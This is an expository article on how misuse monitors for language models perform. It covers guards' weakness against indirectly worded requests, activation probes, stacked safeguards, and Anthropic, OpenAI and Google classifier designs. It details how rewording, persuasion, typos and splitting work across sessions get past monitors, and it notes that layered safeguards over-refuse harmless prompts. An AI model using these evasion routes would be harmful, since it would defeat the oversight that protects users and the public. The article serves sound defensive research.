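Another weakness of comparing refused with answered requests at the same level is that they are different requests, so the model might answer the milder ones while the guards flag the more severe ones. Karne repeated the comparison within eight categories of harm. Averaged over the four guards, recall was higher on refused requests in every category. The model answered 69% of the indirect requests about fraud and other non-violent crime, the highest share of any category. Severity could still vary within a category, but it can't explain why a guard flags the blunt version of a request and passes the indirect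 version of the same request.

### Steering a guard toward "unsafe"

A classifier takes a shortcut when it relies on a feature that usually accompanies the right answer in its training data but isn't what it is supposed to detect. Blunt wording would be an easy shortcut for a guard if nearly all the harmful examples it was trained on were blunt.

Karne tested this inside Qwen3Guard. At each layer, a language model represents every token as a long list of numbers, its activations. For half of the requests, Karne subtracted the activations of the indirect version from those of the blunt version and averaged the differences. This gave a direction that leads from indirect to blunt wording. Karne then took indirect requests from the other half that Gemma had answered, and added a multiple of the average difference while Qwen3Guard processed them:

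new activations = old activations + α × average difference

The text of the requests stayed the same. At α = 1, the push was as large as the average change from indirect to blunt wording. The table shows how many requests the guard flagged, with pushes of the same size in three other directions for comparison.

| Direction of the push | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
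| From indirect to blunt | 26% | 57% | 91% | 100% |
| The same, with the guard's harm direction removed | 26% | 40% | 57% | 85% |
| From indirect to blunt, measured on harmless requests | 26% | 47% | 70% | 96% |
| Random | 26% | 28% | 28% | 26% |

The random pushes had almost no effect, so disturbing the activations isn't enough to change the verdict. The most revealing comparison used 450 harmless prompts that a language model had rewritten at the same three levels. A direction learned from these prompts should contain information about bluntness and very little about harm, yet it changed the guard's verdict almost as effectively.

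This is good evidence that more explicit activations can cause Qwen3Guard to answer "unsafe". It doesn't prove that explicitness accounts for all the guard's misses, or that other guards work the same way. The second row is especially hard to interpret, because Karne removed one estimate of the harm direction and the guard may represent harm along several others. Adding the same push at eight layers may also produce activations that no real text would. Karne claims only that the test is consistent with the other results.

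### Reading the protected model's activations

An activation probe, a classifier that reads the protected model's activations, might catch indirectly worded harmful requests that a text guard misses. This depends on whether the model represents a request as harmful even when it is about to answer it.

To train a probe, an engineer runs labeled harmless and harmful prompts through the protected model and saves the activations at a chosen layer. A linear probe, the simplest kind, learns one weight for each number in the activations. If h is the list of activations, w the list of weights and b a constant, then

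score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w·h + b)))

where w·h means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding the results. Training adjusts w and b until harmful prompts score high and harmless ones score low, and it leaves the protected model unchanged. The probe is very cheap because the model has to compute h anyway. Anthropic uses a probe of this kind in production.

Karne trained two probes on 3,000 prompts, half of them harmful. The linear one read the activations at the last token of the request. The other, an attention probe, took in every token and learned how much weight to give each. Karne also rebuilt Latent Guard, a monitor that needs almost no training. It averages the activations of 100 harmful prompts and of 100 harmless ones, and then measures which average a new prompt resembles more:

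score = cos(h, harmful average) − cos(h, harmless average)

Here cos is the cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. The final score is the mean over several layers.

The linear probe caught 21% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered, the attention probe 22% and Latent Guard 24%. Every text guard except Llama Guard 3 caught more. The three detectors caught between 66% and 71% of the indirect requests that Gemma refused.

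Karne measured how far each request lay along the harm direction in Gemma's activations, in standard deviations of the scores for harmless prompts. Requests that Gemma refused averaged 4.9 when blunt and 3.1 when indirect. The indirect requests it answered averaged only 1.2, below Latent Guard's threshold of 2.1. Gemma apparently represented the answered requests as less harmful, so a monitor built on that representation had little to detect.

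Probes that read a single token are also sensitive to spelling. According to *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026), a typo changes the activations sharply at one token, but the effect fades within a few tokens. A probe that reads the affected token can fail. Reading a few tokens later avoids the problem, so this weakness is easier to fix than a dependence on explicit wording.

### Whether a probe measures harm or refusal

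A probe may appear to work because it detects that the model is about to refuse. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, investigated this with 15 open models and 38 ways of reading a harm score from their activations. They took readings at the end of the user's request and at the last token before the model's reply. Their main test set had 2,248 reworded prompts, including harmful requests with a persuasive justification and harmless ones with alarming words.

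They also trained a simple classifier using TF-IDF, which counts the words and word pairs in a text and gives more weight to rarer ones. The classifier has no access to the protected model, yet it ranked harm better than the original Latent Guard for all 15 models, with an AUROC of 0.75 against a median of 0.62. It was trained on 2,000 examples of each class and the original Latent Guard on only 100, but giving Latent Guard the larger set raised its median only to 0.65.

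The difference nearly disappears at a realistic threshold. For each model, Mishra and colleagues set the monitors to flag as many harmless prompts as the model refused, typically about 4.5%. At that rate, the word-count classifier caught 24% of the harmful prompts and the original Latent Guard caught 23%, while the models themselves refused 32%. A small neural network trained on activations from the end of the request, with 2,000 examples of each class, caught 36%. A similar network that used only the text caught 35%.

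Reading the activations just before the reply worked better. The original Latent Guard calculation caught 44%, against 32% for the models' refusals. Both figures are medians over the 15 models, and the gap between them is larger than the median gain for an individual model, which was 7 percentage points. Latent Guard did clearly better than refusals in 12 models and clearly worse in none.

To find out what this later reading measured, the researchers compared pairs of models on prompts that one had refused and the other had answered. A score that depended only on the prompt would rank these prompts the same way in both models, so it couldn't match the refusals of both. They calculated

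Π = AUROC of A's score for A's refusals + AUROC of B's score for B's refusals − 1

where A and B are the two models. Π is 0 if both have the same score for every prompt, and it rises as each score follows its own model's refusals. Latent Guard's median was 0.42 just before the reply. The model's own probability of starting with a refusal gave 0.49, while all the readings at the end of the request fell between 0.05 and 0.15. Every method that clearly caught more than the models' refusals had a value of at least 0.25.

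The later reading therefore seems to reflect the model's refusal before the model writes it. It can still identify harmful requests better than the refusal does, because a continuous score also registers cases where the model nearly refused. Part of the gain also comes from Mishra and colleagues' labeling rule, which counted a reply as a refusal only if it contained a phrase from a fixed list. In an audit of 135 replies to harmful prompts that this rule had counted as answers, only 13 gave harmful help. Most of the others were partial answers, sanitized answers or refusals in different words. An operator could use the reading to predict a refusal with little compute, but it is a poor independent check because it is likely to miss requests that the model is fully willing to answer.

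These results partly support Karne's explanation. At the end of the request, the score depends mostly on the wording, as expected if explicitness drives it. Just before the reply, the cause is more direct. The monitor reads the model's decision, so it misses the same harmful requests that the model does.

The two studies ranked the monitors differently. Llama Guard 3 caught 40% of the harmful prompts in Mishra and colleagues' test, far more than the original Latent Guard. In Karne's test, it flagged only 15% of the indirect requests, while Latent Guard flagged 44%. The studies used different rewordings, harmless prompts and false-positive rates, so neither ranking is likely to hold for every operator.

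### Why a second guard may add little

Operators often run several guards together, hoping one will catch what another misses. If two guards each miss 10% of harmful requests and their errors are independent, together they miss 1%.

Combining monitors helped much less in Karne's tests. When each monitor's threshold was set separately to flag 1% of harmless prompts, the best pair cut missed requests from 153 to 108 of the 344. But the pair flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts, and gpt-oss-safeguard alone missed 116 at that rate. Karne also tested pairs with thresholds raised so that each pair flagged no more than 1% of harmless prompts in total. When a pair flagged whatever either monitor flagged, none of the 21 pairs beat the best single guard. Averaging the two scores helped only one pair, which missed 133. All seven monitors together missed 184, more than gpt-oss-safeguard alone.

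Karne attributes this to the monitors missing the same kind of request, but the strict thresholds also matter. Because the monitors in a pair share one allowance of false positives, each has to flag less than it would alone. WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard together missed 163 of the 344 requests. If their misses had been independent within those requests, the pair would still have missed about 149, barely fewer than 153. Across all the pairs, overlap added at most 23 misses to the number expected if misses were independent.

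The monitors all miss indirect requests more often than direct ones, even though their misses among indirect requests are nearly independent. Multiplying their overall miss rates therefore underestimates how often they miss the same request in mixed traffic. Suppose two monitors each miss 50% of indirect requests and 4% of direct ones, with independent errors within each group. If the groups are equally large, each monitor misses 27% of requests overall, and multiplying those rates gives a joint miss rate of 7.3%. But both monitors miss 25% of indirect requests and 0.16% of direct ones, so the true joint rate is about 12.6%.

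The same effect appears when an attacker is involved. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards around two older open models with automated attacks that adapted to each safeguard. They describe the failures of two layers with the formula

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and φ is the correlation between the misses. With independent errors, φ is 0 and only the product remains. In the example above, φ is about 0.27.

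On the main model, φ ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 for pairs of safeguards that didn't include the guard, which blocked almost everything. Some harmful aims were easier to achieve than others, which can produce a correlation like this even if the safeguards have no common flaw. Two runs of the same attack with no safeguard in place had a correlation of 0.62. By two different estimates, this difference in difficulty accounted for 71% or 83% of the correlation on the main model. On the second model it accounted for only 34%.

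Karne found correlated failures among monitors that all judged the same text, which nobody was adapting to evade them. Alotaibi and Ahmed also found correlated failures, but they tested each safeguard with prompts written to defeat it specifically. Their correlation therefore shows that the same harmful aims got past different safeguards, perhaps in quite different words. They say an earlier version of their work wrongly described the defenses as failing on the same inputs.

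Adding safeguards can also make a system refuse many more harmless requests. On the main model, the full stack let through about 2% of the attacks and its guard alone let through 3%, a difference too small for the experiment to confirm. The stack refused 83 of 100 harmless prompts, while no single safeguard caused more than 39 refusals.

Layers that work in different ways may miss fewer of the same requests. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, studied filters for the actions of AI agents, such as deleting a database. Of 1,119 proposed actions, 560 should have been blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of these. Both missed the same 5.2%, far above the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. A layer of 174 regular expressions missed 13.4% alone. Combined with one of the judges, it missed 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected.

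Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. For the two judges, ln(0.052) / ln(0.105) is about 1.3, so the second judge added roughly a third of an independent layer. The rules and one judge were worth about two layers.

This is encouraging for agents, whose commands often follow recognizable patterns, but it probably doesn't apply to indirect requests. The rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a field they hadn't been written for, and a politely worded question contains even less that a regular expression can match.

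The results in Yang's study also depend heavily on how researchers count escalations. One judge escalated 47 of the 560 dangerous actions to human review. Its miss rate is 1.4% if those count as caught and 9.8% if they don't, and this choice reversed five of Yang's conclusions. Counting escalations as catches can make a guard that escalates freely look very accurate, even if nobody is available to review them.

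### Retraining on matched wordings

If a guard has learned to rely on explicitness, training it on examples in which explicitness doesn't predict harm should weaken that reliance. Karne fine-tuned Qwen3Guard on 450 of the harmful requests and kept the other 197 for testing. Karne then reset the threshold for each retrained version so that it flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts.

The table first gives recall on 105 test requests that Gemma answered when they were worded indirectly. It then gives false-positive rates on harmless prompts worded indirectly and on XSTest, whose safe prompts include questions such as how to kill a Python process. The last column gives recall on separate harmful requests that use persuasion, such as appeals to authority.

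| Training examples | Recall, answered indirect requests | Harmless indirect prompts flagged | XSTest prompts flagged | Recall, persuasion |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None (original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 8% |
| Harmful originals and ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 12% |
| Harmful requests in three wordings and ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 58% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, both in three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 36% |
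| Both in three wordings, plus OR-Bench | 91% | about 2% | 8.3% | 4% |
| Harmful originals and ordinary harmless prompts, plus OR-Bench | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 0% |
| Both in three wordings, plus rewritten safe prompts with alarming words and a penalty for changing harmless scores | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 23% |

Training the guard on the harmful requests in their original wording raised recall from 24% to 42%. Training it on all three wordings of each request raised recall to 98%. But most of the indirectly worded examples in training were labeled "unsafe", and the guard began to treat indirect wording itself as a sign of harm. It flagged 16% of harmless prompts when they were worded indirectly, compared with less than 1% of the same prompts in their original wording.

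Karne fixed this by including 450 harmless requests in all three wordings. The guard then flagged only 1.1% of indirect harmless prompts and still caught 89% of the answered indirect requests. Lowering the original guard's threshold couldn't match this, since it caught only 68% even at a false-positive rate of 10%.

The new guard still flagged 9.4% of the XSTest prompts. Training on the original harmful requests had produced an even higher rate, so the different wordings were not the cause. In the guard's training data, words such as "kill" appeared in harmful examples but hardly ever in harmless ones.

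An obvious correction is to add safe prompts that resemble harmful ones. Karne added 1,350 of them from OR-Bench, but the XSTest rate fell by only about one point, while recall on persuasive requests fell from 36% to 4%. Average recall on 24 outside test sets fell from 55% to 44%, the same as the original guard's.

According to Karne, the guard learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of safety because OR-Bench prompts approach sensitive subjects indirectly and are always labeled "safe". Persuasive harmful requests use much the same style. When the training data also included indirect harmful examples, recall on Karne's own test requests stayed at 91%. Without those examples, adding OR-Bench reduced recall to 4%, well below the guard's recall before any retraining.

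The last row of the table shows a better correction. Karne rewrote 450 safe requests containing alarming words at all three levels, so that these words also appeared with the label "safe" in every style. A training penalty discouraged changes to the guard's original scores on harmless prompts. The XSTest rate fell to 4.8%, but recall on persuasive requests also fell, from 36% to 23%. An operator would have to choose between flagging more safe requests and missing more harmful ones.

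The training data still needed ordinary harmless text. Karne trained a version whose only harmless examples were the rewritten requests with alarming words, and that version gave very high scores to 7% to 11% of ordinary prompts. Keeping false positives at 1% then required a threshold of 0.9995, and recall on the answered indirect requests fell to 40%.

Llama Guard 3 improved in much the same way. Adding harmful rewrites raised its recall on those requests from 5% to 99%, but it also flagged 38% of indirect harmless prompts. Adding harmless rewrites reduced that false positive rate to 1.3%, with recall at about 90%. However, it was more sensitive to alarming words and flagged 30% of XSTest. The version with the extra safe prompts and the penalty flagged 13%.

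These figures may be somewhat optimistic. The same procedure produced the training and test rewrites, so a guard could have learned the rewriting model's style. The gains on outside test sets were smaller, but they suggest that the guard learned more than that style.

Most of the harmless examples also came from ordinary conversations or used an alarming word innocently, so they don't show how often a retrained guard would flag a hospital security engineer who asks a careful, indirect question about ransomware. An operator with many such users could follow Karne's suggestion and rewrite samples of its own harmful and harmless traffic at several levels of directness, then train on all of them.

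## Checking the answer and the rest of the conversation

A guard can often judge an indirect request better after the model has answered, because a useful answer has to state details that the request only implies. Karne's graders, for example, found harmful answers to most of the softened requests they checked, including many that the guards had passed. However, the graders could compare each answer with the original, unsoftened wording, which a deployed guard wouldn't have.

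### What the answer adds

Suppose a user asks how a group of companies should document payments to one another. The model may explain ordinary tax rules, or it may write a plan for disguising the proceeds of a fraud if earlier messages have steered it toward one. A guard can distinguish these cases only by checking the answer.

Reading the answer can also help operators avoid blocking harmless users. A novelist's alarming question about poison may produce a scene with no usable detail, which the operator has no reason to withhold. Wang, Wei and colleagues point out in *ForeSight* (2026) that the risk in a request doesn't reliably predict the harm in the answer.

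An answer can be just as ambiguous when a guard reads it alone. "Double the amount and leave it overnight" could concern bread dough or an explosive. The first version of Anthropic's system, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), had this weakness because one classifier read the request and a separate one read the answer without it. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives an example the pair could miss. An answer about "food flavorings" looks like cooking advice unless the guard also reads the request, which uses the phrase as a code name for chemical reagents.

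An exchange classifier can make that connection because it evaluates the answer together with the preceding conversation. It still can't distinguish the hospital's security engineer from the extortionist if their whole conversations are identical.

Checking the request still lets the operator stop a plainly harmful one before the model writes anything. Anthropic's exchange classifier therefore scores the request on its own first and keeps scoring once the answer begins.

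### Checking an answer as the model writes it

Most chatbots show an answer while the model is still writing it. To check the finished text first, an operator has to hold all of it back. At 50 tokens a second, the user would see nothing for the 12 seconds it takes to write a 600-token answer. A streaming check avoids this wait by scoring the answer in small batches as the model produces them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an exchange classifier that works this way. It stores its intermediate results for the text it has already read, so it doesn't have to reprocess that text with each new batch.

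A flag partway through an answer stops the rest, but the user keeps whatever was already on the screen. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as stopped if the classifier flagged it at any point, and acknowledge this may understate how many attacks succeeded.

Prohibited information can also reach the user outside the final answer. ChatGPT agent, a product that browses the web and uses software for its user, shows a running account of its work. OpenAI says in the product's system card, a safety report from July 2025, that prohibited biology information could appear briefly in that account even if the final answer never reaches the user. OpenAI expects such fragments to contain too little detail to do much harm.

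Streaming also gives the guard more opportunities to be wrong. If a harmless answer has 50 batches, and each independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a false flag, the guard has about a 0.5% chance of stopping the answer. That is too high for most operators.

Anthropic reduces this problem by smoothing the scores. Its activation probe keeps a running average of its logits:

new average = a × current logit + (1 − a) × previous average

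where a is a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a is 0.1 and the average is −4, which corresponds to a low probability of harm. One token with a logit of 10 raises the average only to −2.6. If the next tokens also have logits of 10, the average passes 0 at the fourth. An isolated odd word therefore doesn't stop the answer, while a harmful passage does so after a short delay. The training method also gives most weight to the most suspicious parts of an exchange, so the probe can learn to pass a harmless opening even if the answer later becomes harmful.

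Wang and colleagues try to detect harmful answers even earlier. Their classifier uses the model's activations just after the first token of the answer to predict whether the finished answer will be harmful. It was right for 79% of Llama 3.1's answers to one set of test prompts, HarmEval. Labeling every answer harmless would have been right for 60%. The best models that used text instead, given the request and the first ten tokens of the answer, were right for 76%.

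The evidence for Qwen3, the other model in the study, is weaker. The published HarmEval scores are consistent with a sample of 94 answers in which only one was harmful, so the high F1 there depends on detecting that one answer. The method also transfers poorly between prompt sets. For Llama 3.1, its F1 averaged 73 when the training and test prompts came from the same set and 52 when they came from different sets. The method may also partly detect the model's decision to refuse, a weakness that Mishra and colleagues found in readings taken just before the reply.

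### How Constitutional Classifiers++ divides the work

An exchange classifier uses a lot of compute if a fairly capable model has to read every conversation. Anthropic's first one used 50% more than the separate classifiers it replaced. Cunningham and colleagues reduced the compute needed with staged screening, in which one classifier checks all traffic and a second, more compute-intensive one checks only what the first flags. Their final system protects Claude Sonnet 4.5 against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

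The first stage is a linear probe that reads Claude's activations throughout the exchange. If the probe's score stays below a threshold, the user receives the answer with no further check. If the score passes the threshold, the exchange goes to a separate exchange classifier, which Anthropic trained from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models. The system then combines the two logits:

final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

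Suppose the probe's logit is 2 and the classifier's is −3. The final logit is 1.1 − 1.35, or −0.25, which corresponds to a score of 0.44. If the classifier's logit had been 1, the final logit would be 1.55 and the score 0.82. A strongly negative logit from one classifier can outweigh a moderately positive one from the other. But the larger classifier only runs on exchanges that the probe flags, so it can't correct the probe's misses.

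Cunningham and colleagues write that the probe "escalates" suspicious exchanges, meaning that it sends them to the second classifier. Anthropic compares this to calling a manager, but no person reads the exchange before the system refuses or answers. In practice, the block is automatic and follows a more careful check.

The first-stage probe can flag exchanges freely because a flag triggers a second check and doesn't by itself block the answer. Anthropic tested the system from December 1, 2025, to January 1, 2026, in a shadow deployment, which normally means that a system scores real traffic without acting on it. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system marked 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. More than 99% of the exchanges that the probe flagged would therefore have gone through.

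### Where the savings come from

The cost of a two-stage system for each exchange is roughly

cost = c₁ + p × c₂

where c₁ is the cost of the first classifier, c₂ the cost of the second, and p the share of traffic that reaches the second. In an intermediate version of Anthropic's system, the first classifier was a language model about a third as expensive as the second, and about 10% of traffic went on to the second. If c₂ is 1, the cost is 0.33 + 0.10, or 0.43, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it. Making the second stage cheaper would have saved little.

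A probe removes most of the remaining compute because it reuses activations that Claude already computes. With c₁ close to 0 and 5.5% of traffic going on to the next stage, the compute falls to about 0.055, an eighth of the previous figure. The table compares the four systems and gives their compute relative to Anthropic's version of the older design with separate classifiers.

| System | Relative cost | Production queries refused |
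|---|---:|---:|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | 100% | 0.073% |
| Single exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two language models in stages | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system uses about one fortieth as much compute as the single exchange classifier. A newer, more efficient classifier accounts for a factor of three in that reduction, and the stages and the probe account for a factor of about 13. Anthropic estimates that the whole system would add roughly 1% to the compute used by Claude Opus 4.

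The table also shows that the last saving comes with more refusals. If the rates come from comparable traffic, the final system would refuse 500 queries per million, compared with 380 for the single exchange classifier. An operator might well accept 120 more refusals per million for so large a saving, particularly as testers paid to break these systems found serious weaknesses least often in the final version. None of the testers found a single method that worked on all the target questions.

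Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% refusal rate as the share of all queries that the system refused. Anthropic describes it as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but some of the refused queries may have been harmful, so refused harmless queries make up at most 0.05% of traffic. Anthropic also describes the rate as an 87% drop from its original system, measured from the 0.38% in the 2025 paper. Measured from the 0.073% in the table, the drop is about 32%. The refusal rate doesn't measure how many harmful exchanges the system missed.

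Combining the two scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues compared scores on about 7,000 exchanges in which testers had tried to obtain prohibited help. The probe and a classifier ranked the exchanges less similarly than two classifiers did. The combination stopped more attacks than either part alone, although the researchers chose the weights using the same exchanges, which may slightly exaggerate the gain.

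This seems to conflict with Karne's finding that a second monitor rarely helps, but the two studies tested different things. Karne's probes monitor the request, while Anthropic's also monitors the answer. Anthropic also trained its classifiers for one narrow group of harms, so its result may not extend to a general guard for fraud, violence and self-harm. Anthropic's probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than its classifiers did, which is a good reason not to let the probe refuse anything by itself.

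### OpenAI's topic filter and reasoning monitor

OpenAI also uses two automatic stages in the system it described for ChatGPT agent, but the first is a fast classifier that checks whether a text concerns biology, not whether it shows signs of harm. If the text concerns biology, a reasoning model assigns it to a category of biological threat, if any applies, and so decides whether the user may see it. The categories separate help with weapons, detailed help that could serve either medicine or weapons, and general explanations. The system runs on all the product's traffic and checks the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

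A topic filter should be less sensitive to the softened wording that gets past ordinary guards, because a politely phrased question about a virus is still about biology. But it also sends every biology student's homework to the second stage, which takes more compute. The method also needs a subject with a fairly clear boundary. Fraud lacks one, because a plan for moving stolen money can look like a question about accounting, company law or international payments.

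OpenAI published separate results for each stage:

| Stage | What it has to detect | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Topic classifier | Text about biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Prohibited biology content | 83.8% | 64.7% |

OpenAI set the topic classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology content in a sample resembling real traffic. It tested the reasoning monitor on deliberately difficult examples, including attacks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases that biology experts had labeled. The monitor's recall on ordinary harmful requests is therefore probably higher than 83.8%. Its precision may not be higher in real traffic, because prohibited content is much rarer there than in the test. OpenAI says it accepted lower precision in return for high recall, and that the system will sometimes block safe uses.

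A harmful text has to pass through the first stage before the second can catch it, so

overall recall = first-stage recall on harmful texts × second-stage recall on the texts that arrive

Multiplying the two recall figures in the table, which gives 80%, doesn't reliably estimate the recall of the whole system. The topic classifier's 96% recall is for biology of every kind, and a detailed question about making a pathogen more dangerous may be easier to recognize as biology than an average biology text. OpenAI would need to run both stages on the same set of harmful requests to measure overall recall.

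OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) has the latest description. One layered, automated system now covers biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. It monitors relevant prompts and answers, sends higher-risk cyber content for deeper review, and blocks answers that violate the policy. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers, so that the two layers are less likely to fail on the same requests.

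OpenAI has also added activation classifiers, which it first used with GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra. If the activations suggest that the model may be about to write something harmful, the system pauses the stream to the user while a separate check runs. Less harmful text reaches the user than with an ordinary streaming check, and harmless answers still arrive after a short delay. The recall figures from 2025 describe an earlier system and may not hold for this one.

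### Google's two thresholds

Google's design uses the second classifier at a different point. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) studies probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to filter because attackers' questions closely resemble defenders' questions, and both can resemble ordinary programming. The probes read only the user's input, so they judge the request before any answer exists.

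The design uses two thresholds for the probe's score. The system passes requests that score at or below the lower threshold and flags those at or above the upper one without a further check. A language model classifies only the requests in between, and its result replaces the probe's. In Anthropic's system, by contrast, even a very high probe score leads to a second check, and the probe's score still counts in the final result.

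Skipping the second check on high scores saves time and computation, but the probe's confident mistakes then affect users directly. This matters more for cybersecurity than for nuclear weapons, since far more people have legitimate reasons to ask about it. Kramár and colleagues accounted for this by giving false positives the most weight in the error rate they tried to minimize.

By that measure, the combined system had a lower error rate than either the probe or Gemini 2.5 Flash alone when it consulted Gemini on 8% of prompts, though the margins of uncertainty were wide. A cheaper setting, at about one fiftieth of Gemini's running cost, still did slightly better than Gemini alone. The researchers also found that probes trained on short prompts can fail on long ones, and that their methods did little against attackers who adapt. Google has deployed probes based on this work in public versions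 of Gemini.

### Harm that builds up over a conversation

A user can split a harmful project into requests that each look harmless. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) compared ways of monitoring such conversations. They started with 582 harmful and 583 harmless tasks that earlier researchers had divided into series of requests. They then used Google's Gemma 4 to write the replies of an AI agent carrying out the requests and to simulate the output of the agent's tools.

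Each monitor in the table is again the language model Gemma 4, which rated how suspicious the conversation was from 1 to 10 as it went along. Recall is the share of harmful conversations flagged at any point, using a threshold that flagged at most 10% of the harmless ones. The last column gives the share in which the first flag came at the right time, after the agent first committed to something harmful and before it achieved the overall goal.

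| What the monitor read and judged | AUROC | Recall | First flag at the right time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| The agent's current message only | 0.904 | 78% | 33% |
| The whole conversation, for the overall intent | 0.960 | 96% | 17% |
| The whole conversation, for the agent's current action | 0.952 | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious passages that another model had extracted | 0.953 | 93% | 50% |

The monitor missed 22% of harmful conversations when it read one message at a time and 4% when it read the whole conversation. Reading single messages still worked fairly well, probably because the monitor read the agent's messages and not the user's. In many of the conversations, the agent does something concretely harmful well before the final step, and a single message can reveal that. The full transcript may matter more when every message looks innocent on its own.

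False alarms are a serious obstacle to using these results. If 100 of an operator's 10,000 conversations were harmful, a monitor that reads whole conversations would flag about 96 of them, along with up to 990 harmless ones, so only about 9% of its flags would be correct. The one-message monitor would flag 78 harmful conversations with the same number of false alarms, so about 7% of its flags would be correct. Ordinary traffic might produce fewer false alarms, because the benchmark's harmless conversations were built to resemble the harmful ones. But a 10% false-alarm allowance is still 200 times the refusal rate of Anthropic's production system, and a test with fewer than 600 harmless conversations can't measure recall at a rate that low.

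Most of the badly timed flags came too early. The monitors often reacted to harmless preparatory steps, and in one of 21 early flags that Pramod and colleagues inspected, nothing harmful had happened at all. The 17% in the table understates how well the monitor that judged overall intent did, because that monitor often flagged the user's message just before the agent agreed to help. The benchmark counts that as early, but an operator who wants to prevent the harm would probably welcome it. Corrected for this, the monitor did about as well as the one that judged the agent's actions. The timing figures are somewhat optimistic, however, because the researchers chose the best threshold after seeing the results. With thresholds fixed in advance, the figures fell by about 12 percentage points on average.

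The monitors had particular trouble with refusals. Pramod and colleagues copied harmful conversations and changed the copies so that the agent refused at the point where it had originally begun to help. With most of the models they tried, the monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. Such flags prevent no harmful answers, and they would give human reviewers many more conversations to read if an operator escalated flagged ones.

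What the monitor judges also matters if the same monitor has to detect injection. On a separate set of conversations with injected instructions, the monitor that looked for overall intent had an AUROC of 0.52, close to chance, while the one that judged the agent's actions reached 0.985. This is probably because the user in those conversations intends no harm, but the agent's actions are still harmful.

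All of these conversations are synthetic. One model wrote every reply and tool output, and language models labeled when the harm began. A second model also labeled 40 of the conversations, and the two labels matched exactly in about two thirds of them. Pramod and colleagues caution that good results in their test don't show how a monitor would perform against someone trying to evade it.

Reading everything also costs more as a conversation grows. If a conversation has n messages of L tokens each, and the monitor reads the whole transcript again after every message, it reads

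L × n(n + 1) / 2

tokens in total. With 70 messages of 200 tokens, that is 497,000 tokens, compared with 14,000 if the monitor reads each message once. Storing intermediate results, as Anthropic's exchange classifier does, avoids most of the repeated work. An operator could also combine the approaches by screening each exchange cheaply and reading the full transcript only when a few exchanges look suspicious. The risk is again that the first stage finds nothing suspicious in any single exchange.

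### Harm spread across sessions and accounts

A monitor that reads one conversation can't detect a project that extends over several. OpenAI's Astra card says that a user can combine individually permitted steps across sessions, accounts, products and tools, so it assesses cyber risk for whole operations instead of single answers. For conversations about self-harm and violence, OpenAI uses a safeguard called safety context to combine warning signs from different conversations. OpenAI also gives its monitors more context for accounts it considers high risk.

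These methods depend on the operator knowing which conversations belong together. OpenAI has a separate monitor for agents that exceed their instructions, but it can't join some requests from outside software into one history because they arrive without a lasting conversation identifier. A misuse monitor that received the same requests would have the same problem.

In 2025, OpenAI judged the risk from information combined across sessions to be low for ChatGPT agent. It based this on a test in which people without a background in biology took two one-hour quizzes about making biological threats, one with the agent and one without any language model. The agent didn't produce a large improvement, but the researchers had designed the test to detect only a large one. OpenAI also expects a real attempt to take weeks or months, so results from an hour with the agent are weak evidence about such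 an attempt.

The Astra card contains a better argument. Someone trying to make a biological weapon would probably need repeated, specific help, so one answer that gets past one layer of protection is less worrying. If a guard catches each dangerous request with probability r, and its misses are independent, the chance of catching at least one of k requests is

1 − (1 − r)^k

If a guard has a 30% chance (r) of flagging each request, independently of the others, it has about a 97% chance of flagging at least one of 10 requests (k). Even a mediocre guard would then detect most long projects. In practice, the requests come from one person, concern one subject and may all have the same careful wording, so a guard that misses the first is more likely to miss the others. If each request looks harmless, r may be little higher than the guard's false-positive rate.

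The same formula applies to harmless users with long histories. At a false-positive rate of 0.05%, someone with 1,000 harmless exchanges has about a 39% chance of at least one false flag. The chance would be higher for a biologist, whose work resembles what the guard is meant to flag. For an operator who links conversations, a single flag in a long history is therefore weak evidence of misuse, and the operator needs a rule that accounts for how often the person uses the system and for what.

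## How to set the thresholds for blocking and escalating

An operator who wants to block some flagged requests automatically and send others to a person needs two thresholds. In a hypothetical example, 1,000 of a million requests are harmful. At a loose threshold, the guard catches 80% of the harmful requests and flags 1% of the harmless ones. At a strict threshold, it catches 50% and flags 0.05%.

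| Guard's score | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Total | Share harmful |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Above the strict threshold | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 50% |
| Between the two thresholds | 300 | 9,490 | 9,790 | 3.1% |
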